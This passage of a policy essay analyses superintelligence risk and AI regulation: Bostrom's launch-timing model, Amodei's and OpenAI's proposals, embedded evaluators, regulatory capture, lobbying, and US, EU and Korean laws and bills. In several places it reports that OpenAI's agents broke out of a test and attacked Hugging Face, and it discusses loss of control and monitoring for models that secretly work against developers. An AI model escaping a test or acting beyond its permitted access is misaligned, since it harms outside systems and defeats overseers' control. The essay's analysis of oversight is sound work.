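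The answer changes if the aim is to keep humanity alive, because humanity doesn't die of old age. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) assumes a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes and the same 10% safety progress. By the same reasoning, the launch should wait until the risk from AI is about 1%. Binder points out that people who care mostly about their own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says his results don't support any particular policy by themselves.

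Other changes can also reverse his results. If there were a cure for ageing that didn't require superintelligence, people would lose much less by waiting. People who care less about benefits in the distant future should also usually wait longer, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. But if superintelligence would make life much better as well as longer, their preference for earlier benefits is a reason to hurry.

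His practical advice is to move fast towards a system powerful enough to matter, then pause before deploying it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. In one version, he assumes that the risk would nearly halve in the first 16 months of the pause and then fall much more slowly. If the risk started at 20%, the best pause would last 16 months, and people would launch with a risk of about 10%. He made up these rates for illustration, and the result depends mostly on them. If safety research doesn't speed up once the system exists, there is no reason to rush to build it.

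Bostrom would also use test results to set the date. In his model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 20% of the time. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, which is the difference people would most need to know.

A more basic problem with pausing so late is that an AI system can do harm before it is launched. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test. His model places the danger at launch and assumes that researchers can safely keep a finished superintelligence in the laboratory while they work on it. A pause meant to give researchers time to study dangerous systems has to begin while they can still contain them.

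## Why do developers ask for strong regulation, and should they be believed?

Some of the companies that would have to contain such systems want governments to require it. Dario Amodei would let officials stop Anthropic from training a model, and OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. Businesses sometimes ask for regulation, but rarely because their own product might kill everyone, and many people suspect a trick.

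Developers argue that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, whose promises to be just as careful are hard to check because most of the work that matters happens inside private laboratories. A law enforced by inspectors would delay every company by roughly the same amount, and none would have to guess what the others were doing. Amodei adds that a single careless developer could endanger the public however well the rest behave. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

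This reasoning is good if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where only an outsider can change the incentives. But a company that cared nothing about safety could make the same argument if it expected the rules to hurt its rivals more. Each company's detailed proposals and private lobbying are better evidence of what it wants.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's demands have grown. In June 2025 he asked for a national law requiring leading developers to disclose their safety policies, Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reported. A year later he wanted compulsory tests, and a government that could block or reverse the release of a model that failed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He came to support slowing AI development more recently. In January 2026 he still thought it basically impossible, because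 autocracies would press on if democracies held back, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*.

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which can happen in any order. In the first, each frontier company would permanently take in embedded evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows the practices it claims to. They would also report incidents and examine both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic committed to this immediately. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company can send the evaluators away, and it risks little more than embarrassment if it breaks its word. Amodei therefore wants governments to make the arrangement mandatory for every frontier company.

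In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and the embedded evaluators would verify that each company complied. Amodei would have the companies start voluntarily because laws take time, but the government would have to help with antitrust law and impose any serious penalty for cheating.

The third step is an agreement with authoritarian states, above all China, "to the extent this is possible". Governments would have to monitor each other, and a government that caught another cheating could do little except retaliate or go back to racing.

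### Five principles for a law

In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would apply only to frontier companies. The table draws on the accounts of Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Principle | What a company would have to do | Who would check | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess alignment, monitoring and security when it starts training a frontier model, starts using it internally and releases it; disclose serious incidents | Independent auditors | Auditors expose a poor assessment; any block comes under the next principle |
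| Testing and auditing | Submit models to tests on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security | Government agencies, or outside testers they license | Regulators can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outside assessors access like an employee's | The evaluators, on the model of bank supervisors | Evaluators report it; regulators have the power to act |
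| Speed limit on self-improvement | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next ones, except for safety work | A qualified agency | The agency can extend the wait |
| Pacing | Improve safety and security before a model passes set levels of capability | A qualified agency, such as the US government's AI testing centre, CAISSI | The agency can block training or deployment |

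The biggest change from earlier proposals is that officials could act before a model goes on sale. Most of the safety rules Anthropic used to support applied to commercial releases, and such rules would have done nothing about OpenAI's agents, which did their damage during a test.

The speed limit could set Anthropic back, because the wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which involves no humans, but would also slow researchers who use AI as an assistant. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If each counted as a large enough advance to trigger the wait, a 90-day delay would leave its researchers working with a model one or two generations old. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about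 80% of the company's recent acceleration to its use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

The pacing principle is the vaguest. Amodei prefers limits on capability to limits on compute, but he proposes no levels and leaves the agency to set them. Until someone sets them, no one can say whether the rule would have stopped any existing model.

Amodei also wants federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed in most areas, and he says that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits if it was careless. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agrees with both points.

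### Why he still opposes a pause

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can make it safe.

The first reason is an argument against pausing alone, and it is much weaker if China pauses too. The second counts against any delay, including the one Amodei proposes, so it can only settle how long a delay should be. The third reason therefore matters most. Amodei thinks careful training, good monitoring and a willingness to hold models back can make the risk "very small", and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

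Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this without showing it, and doesn't explain how Anthropic would discover it was wrong in time to stop, as it has promised to do. He reasonably asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. If Amodei would accept a pause on those terms, his disagreement with many campaigners is about diplomacy. If not, it is about how hard alignment is, and he should give the public a fuller argument. In 2025 he estimated a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That doesn't contradict his optimism, since he may have meant what happens if companies are careless, but it does mean that a great deal depends on making the right choices.

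### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be. The second would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability levels. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

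Altman and Brockman's first principle goes further than Amodei's position in one respect. They think even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so solving alignment would not be enough to justify building it. In September, Altman had also warned that one person or company might end up with too much power (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*). An obedient superintelligence makes that danger worse, and limiting its intelligence might reduce both dangers. Altman and Brockman also write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they want every frontier developer to make the same commitment (quoted in People Matters, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*).

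OpenAI's post is much weaker on enforcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the post gives no figure for the first limit, no verifier, no penalty and no specific role for government. The companies would agree on the standards among themselves. OpenAI suggests using perplexity as part of the measure, but it calculates its own scores with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

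That is an odd retreat, because OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules less than three months earlier. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever had also suggested an international authority, like the one for atomic energy, that could inspect the most advanced projects and restrict them. They wanted it to focus on systems more powerful than any existing technology and leave weaker ones alone, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported.

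### What the other leaders want

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call in September, and Semafor reported in 2025 that he wanted internationally agreed rules. Elon Musk's whole response to the September essay was "Dario is right", which endorses no particular policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. His record is mixed. He signed the 2023 pause letter about two weeks after registering his own AI company, but in 2024 he supported a California safety bill that most of the industry opposed.

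Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with the call to slow down, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia might sell fewer chips if the industry slowed, so his scepticism deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's alarm.

Microsoft and Meta have dealt with regulators very differently. In 2023 Microsoft proposed licences for the most powerful models. In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, but Meta refused. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

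### What the evaluators can see

Companies have begun to carry out only one part of Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators, so it offers a test of whether their promises can be believed. In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic by giving evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
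| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves the staff they talk to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
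| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mostly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish findings |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list can contact its team, but the team must then involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That requirement would deter most people from reporting a problem with their employer.

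OpenAI answered that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It does share a lot, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo's contract also has some decent protections, which Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refused to confirm it.

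Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) It also reports that the researchers who earlier investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent only six days on site in total, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they didn't trust. Four months is a real improvement, but six people in a company of roughly 10,000 do not have an employee's access if they can't choose whom to talk to.

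Anthropic's record is better but incomplete. METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff and saw results from unreleased models. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot". He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

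McCandlish has a point, because publishing how to speed up AI research would defeat the purpose of pacing. A regulator could solve the problem by reading the full report in confidence, as bank supervisors do. McCandlish also said this review was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic promised in September. Amodei says the evaluators have since started work, but Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered the full access it pledged, because both have trade secrets to protect.

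### Rules that keep rivals out

Economists call it *regulatory capture* when firms shape the rules that govern them to serve themselves. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Donald Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. More recently he complained that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. *National Review* has similar suspicions about Amodei and Altman.

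Large companies sometimes support regulation that puts their competitors at a disadvantage. In 2009 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported a US law that gave regulators power over tobacco. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder to win customers from the market leader.

Amodei answers in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework Anthropic published in June would apply only to companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the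 burden of regulation.

The exemption answers the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but it doesn't help a challenger that has just grown past the limit. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. A limit that rose gradually, or a public fund for the evaluators, would reduce the largest companies' advantage.

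The charge of regulatory capture fits some of Amodei's principles much better than others. Anthropic already tests its models and writes risk reports, so a law requiring these would mostly cost other companies money. But a company trying to hobble its rivals probably wouldn't have chosen the waiting period, which would fall hardest on companies that gain the most from using AI in their own research. Anthropic seems to be one of them.

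### Warnings before a share sale

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest such sale on record, according to the Associated Press. It had already confidentially filed draft papers for the listing when Amodei published his September essay, and critics noticed the timing. A warning that a product could take over the internet also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

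In the November essay, Amodei came close to advertising Claude when he wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had sped up the work. Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day.

But the sale doesn't explain much. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, long before Anthropic existed, and the November essay came eleven days after the listing. The essay would also be a strange way to reassure investors, since in it he asked for laws that could stop his company from training its product. Before the listing, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno. Companies going public must disclose serious risks by law, so the warnings are weak evidence of good motives, but they make it less likely that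 the calls for regulation were a sales pitch.

Karpf (2026) makes a better criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says it comes second to the business, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Shareholders will now expect growth every quarter. That gives future managers of Anthropic a stronger reason to ignore Amodei's warnings, though it doesn't make the warnings insincere.

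### Should the companies set the pace?

Karpf's main objection is that an industry shouldn't design its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He also doubts the comparison with banking. Bank supervisors have authority because the law puts them there and backs them with heavy fines. Without that legal backing, he expects oversight more like that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books while earning large fees from it.

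Money is part of the problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work will be tempted to apply to Anthropic, and may go easy on a company they hope to join. If they earn the same, he suspects the money will come from Anthropic investors.

METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That would pay nearly 180 people $400,000 each for a year if METR spent it on nothing else, so a lack of money need not be the problem. It still matters who funds an evaluator and who can dismiss it. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

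Karpf is less fair when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In his September essay, Amodei had already asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and by November he was writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". The two men now agree more about the need for a public authority than Karpf's article suggests. They still disagree about who should write the rules, and Karpf is right about that. Legislators need the companies' technical knowledge, but they can get it by questioning company staff, without letting the companies draft the rules.

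### Who would enforce the rules?

Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts that they would constrain companies much. A company can write a risk report that satisfies the letter of the law but reveals little. He says Anthropic has already prepared one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own policy separate. The leading companies already test their models, so requiring tests changes little unless someone independent decides what counts as a pass.

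His criticism applies most strongly to the reports and less to the principles that let officials block a model, since blocking is a severe penalty for a company that depends on releasing new ones. But the power to block works only if officials will use it, and the banking precedent is discouraging. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it. They had seen many of the problems but failed to make the bank fix them quickly enough.

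Anthropic may already have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research set by its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had after reading her colleagues' report, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. However good that analysis is, the company is deciding for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, and a law based on Amodei's principles would give that decision to somebody else.

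### The bill Anthropic circulated

Amodei's public proposals look less impressive beside the draft bill his company was showing to members of Congress. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Anthropic confirmed it was genuine. The table compares the draft's terms, as described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, with what Amodei asked for six weeks later.

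| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Federal law is mainly a floor, and states can go further in most areas |
| Who can block a model | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks | Regulators |
| Grounds for blocking | Imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or badly injuring more than 50 people | Unacceptable risk, or capability that outruns safety |
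| Outside testers | Registered with the Commerce Department; developers can pay them directly | Government agencies, or testers they license |
| Wait before self-improvement | None | 60 to 90 days |

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety rules, said that passing Anthropic's draft bill would leave people less protected from catastrophe than existing law does. His main objection, included in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, was that states would lose the power to suspend a dangerous model, while the federal government would have to meet a very high standard to use its own. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, but weaker in important ways than a bill already before the House. He was surprised that auditors would need no government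 licence, since they would then compete to offer companies the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, replied that Anthropic's draft bill put earlier ideas into legal language at legislators' request, and that some of Amodei's newer ideas were not ready. In the statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino defended narrow limits on state law and said the danger thresholds came from California's rules. He promised to clarify what states could still do. He also noted, correctly, that the draft would let a court halt a model's internal use and require companies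 to report a model that broke out and reached outside systems.

Anthropic has an understandable reason to want a judge involved. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A president who dislikes a company could easily misuse a power to shut it down. That explains the high bar for blocking a model, but it doesn't explain the unlicensed auditors or the loss of state powers. A judge also can't do much about a danger that nobody can prove is imminent, and the loss of control that Amodei fears may be such a danger.

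### Lobbying and election money

Anthropic has supported more regulation than its main rivals. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and a way to shut them down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder California bill, which became law. The same year Amodei called a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws "far too blunt", while OpenAI asked the White House for protection from state rules.

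Altman's position has changed over time. He told the Senate in May 2023 that an agency should license powerful models. In the same period, OpenAI was lobbying the European Union not to class general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. His latest proposals may well be sincere, but a legislator would be unwise to assume he will keep supporting them.

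Both sides of the regulation debate put money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that prefers light national rules to stricter state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million that year, and the same amount to a fund that supports Trump. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action (no relation to the polling firm), which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. The journalist Teddy Schleifer reported that Meta put $65 million into politics and then, unusually, withdrew $25 million of it.

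| Company | Rules it supported | Rules it fought or tried to weaken | Known election money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | California's 2025 safety law; the EU code | Sought changes to California's 2024 bill; drafted a bill to override some state laws | $20 million, for candidates who favour safeguards |
| OpenAI | The EU code; mandatory national rules, in 2026 | California's 2024 bill; state laws generally, in 2025 | $25 million from its president and his wife to Leading the Future |
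| Meta | None comparable | California's 2024 bill; declined the EU code | $65 million, less $25 million withdrawn |

Brockman's donations are his own, not OpenAI's, but he also co-wrote the November post. His money helped a campaign against the sponsor of a safety law a year before he wrote that people must remain in control. He may think that AI should be regulated through national standards rather than state laws, but the post would be more convincing if it had asked for a national law.

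Anthropic's priorities are also selective. Maxwell Zeff, in his newsletter *Model Behavior*, found that the industry has put much less effort into state laws on data centre costs and job losses than into those on catastrophic risk. Anthropic told him it was eager to discuss other issues, but it has not organised a similar campaign for them. Those priorities might well reflect a sincere fear of extinction, or a preference for rules about future disasters over rules about the company's present business.

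### Telling sincerity from self-interest

Support for a rule is informative only if an insincere company would be unlikely to give it. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that a company is sincere or merely self-interested. The company then backs a rule that costs it nothing, which a sincere company would do 90% of the time and a self-interested one 80%. The chance that it is sincere becomes

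0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

The legislator has learned almost nothing. If the rule would hurt the company badly, so that a sincere one would back it 60% of the time and a self-interested one only 10%, the result is

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%.

Most of what the companies have done so far is closer to the first case. Writing essays requires little sacrifice, and Anthropic's $20 million is about 0.025 per cent of what it raised in November. The waiting period would be closer to the second case if Anthropic lobbied Congress for it as hard as it has lobbied for anything else. Its next draft bill will be better evidence than Amodei's next essay. OpenAI could provide similar evidence by supporting a regulator that can check its perplexity scores and stop it at a set level. Either company could also let its evaluators speak to anyone and publish what they find.

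People are usually sincere and self-interested at the same time. Someone who believes their company is the most careful will find it easy to believe that whatever helps the company also helps the world.

Policymakers can judge a proposal without knowing why developers support it. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came out in favour of international limits. It expected to profit from selling substitutes, but the limits were still right. If cautious developers really do lose out to competitors, a binding rule helps whether Amodei asks for it out of fear or greed.

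Developers' motives matter more in the parts of a law that outsiders can't easily judge, such as the capability level that triggers a block, or which new models count as "much more capable". A company that knows its own unreleased models could suggest a threshold that it will never reach, or one that only its rivals will. Legislators can safely borrow the idea of a threshold from Amodei or Altman, but the number should come from someone who has seen the models and owns no shares in the company.

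## How far are governments willing to go?

California, New York and South Korea have all set their thresholds for regulating AI models at 10²⁶ training operations, and the European Union applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models from 10²⁵. These laws differ much more in what they require of companies above the threshold. As of 4 December 2026, the rules in force mostly required companies to describe their precautions and report accidents. No American or European law clearly empowered officials to halt a training run, although two bills in Congress would.

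### Promises and private reviews

The lightest measure is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It mostly commits the companies to steps such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, the Associated Press reported, though it leaves room for later regulation. The accord has no model-size threshold, no enforcement agency and no penalty for noncompliance. A company might hesitate to dismiss an auditor after promising the president it would hire one, but the auditor would have no power to stop anything the company did.

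Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the requested access period fell from 90 days in an earlier draft to about a month in the signed order. Trump had put off signing the stricter draft after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The reviews are mainly about cyberattacks, so they address extinction risk only to the extent that hacking could lead to it.

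The administration also kept the details of the reviews confidential. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, sent Trump a coalition letter asking him to publish them. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, since a company that knew them could train its model to pass, but it's harder to defend hiding the procedure, because outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would have any consequence.

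### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier AI. It requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a plan for managing such risks and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act is similar, but the version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million.

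| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Enforcer and largest fine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety plan; report serious incidents within 15 days | State attorney general; $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Much the same, with 72 hours to report | State attorney general; $3 million for a repeated violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
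| European Union, AI Act | More than 10²⁵ for the strictest duties | Test models, reduce "systemic" risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | Assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life; report the results | Science ministry; 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |

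Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly audits by outsiders. California's SB 813, as its sponsor introduced it in 2025, would instead have the state approve private organisations to certify developers as careful, and a certified developer would gain some protection against lawsuits. That would reward companies for submitting to inspection, but companies might also look for the most lenient inspector. California now has a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed it up, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

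These laws cover AI takeover, at least on paper. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident, and it includes models that evade their developer's control. But the law doesn't require stronger precautions against extinction than against an incident that barely meets this definition. A company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

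The European Commission has the strongest power of any enforcer in the table, because it can require a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The company could still train that model in Texas and use it there for research. South Korea's science minister can order a developer to correct a violation, but the fine for ignoring the order is about as much as a frontier company earns in a minute.

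The US government has also stopped models without any such law, as it did with Anthropic's in June. So the government has leverage when the president wants to use it, but this is a poor substitute for a rule because it depends on one person's opinion of the danger or the company.

### Bills that could block a model

Several bills in Congress would let officials do more than collect reports.

| Bill | What would trigger government action | What officials could stop | Status on 4 December 2026 |
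|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain catastrophic incidents | AI systems already running | Its sponsor plans to push it in the new Congress |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | Release of a model that has not gone through federal testing | Introduced in 2025, not passed |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Officials judge a model unsafe | Release | No published text |
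| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use | In House committees; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training with 10²⁵ operations or more, or any superintelligence | Development and release | In committee |

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical means to shut down their systems and let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a version in which only the companies control the switch. Either bill would help after some accidents. But a switch works only if somebody notices the problem in time, and OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The system must also still be running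 on computers its owner controls.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make the Department of Energy test the largest models for dangerous behaviour. Companies that refused would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill mentions loss of control, but its main sanction applies to releasing a model, and OpenAI's agents did their damage before any release.

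Senate Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been drafting a bill that includes a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The bill would let officials block an unsafe model's release and let the company challenge them in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the negotiators still disagreed in September about who should run the safety tests. Cruz describes the aim as preventing biological and nuclear catastrophes, which is narrower than preventing AI takeover.

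### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed of these bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Its duties increase with the size of the company:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has to publish a report on it before releasing it, and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents.
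- A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and earned more than $50 million, has to publish a safety plan, follow it and pay for a yearly audit.
- A company that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion has to let a licensed outside organisation examine its records at any time.

If that organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable if the secretary makes a fresh finding. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists a fine of up to $10 million a day for disobeying an order, and criminal charges for wilful violations. Breaking the ordinary disclosure rules would cost up to $1 million a day. A year of those smaller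 fines would take about 0.7% of revenue from a company that brings in $50 billion a year, so only the larger fine would do it serious financial harm.

This power could stop a training run, but the conditions for using it are strict. The bill uses California's threshold for catastrophic risk, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and the danger must be present or impending. OpenAI would have had to report July's break-in as a loss of control. But to suspend the company's work, the secretary would have needed to show that the agents, which were apparently trying to understand a test, were about to cause harm on that scale. If a government waits until a takeover is imminent, it will probably act too late to prevent it.

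The inspectors' standard is also difficult to apply. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), they judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, so an inspector who agreed with Yann LeCun and one who agreed with Evan Hubinger could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

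A less obvious flaw is that the bill lets officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but never lower it. If better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a company could match one of today's 10²⁶-operation models with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The bill wouldn't cover the new model, even though it would be just as dangerous.

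A new under secretary of commerce would enforce the FRONTIER Act. The under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and would also license inspectors and read incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the bill for assigning all this work while doing little to set up the office that has to do it.

Trahan was rewriting the bill in November. Lau and colleagues report that her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. That would bring the law closer to addressing the danger that most worries people who expect extinction, though disclosure alone wouldn't slow self-improvement.

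### A ban with a pause attached

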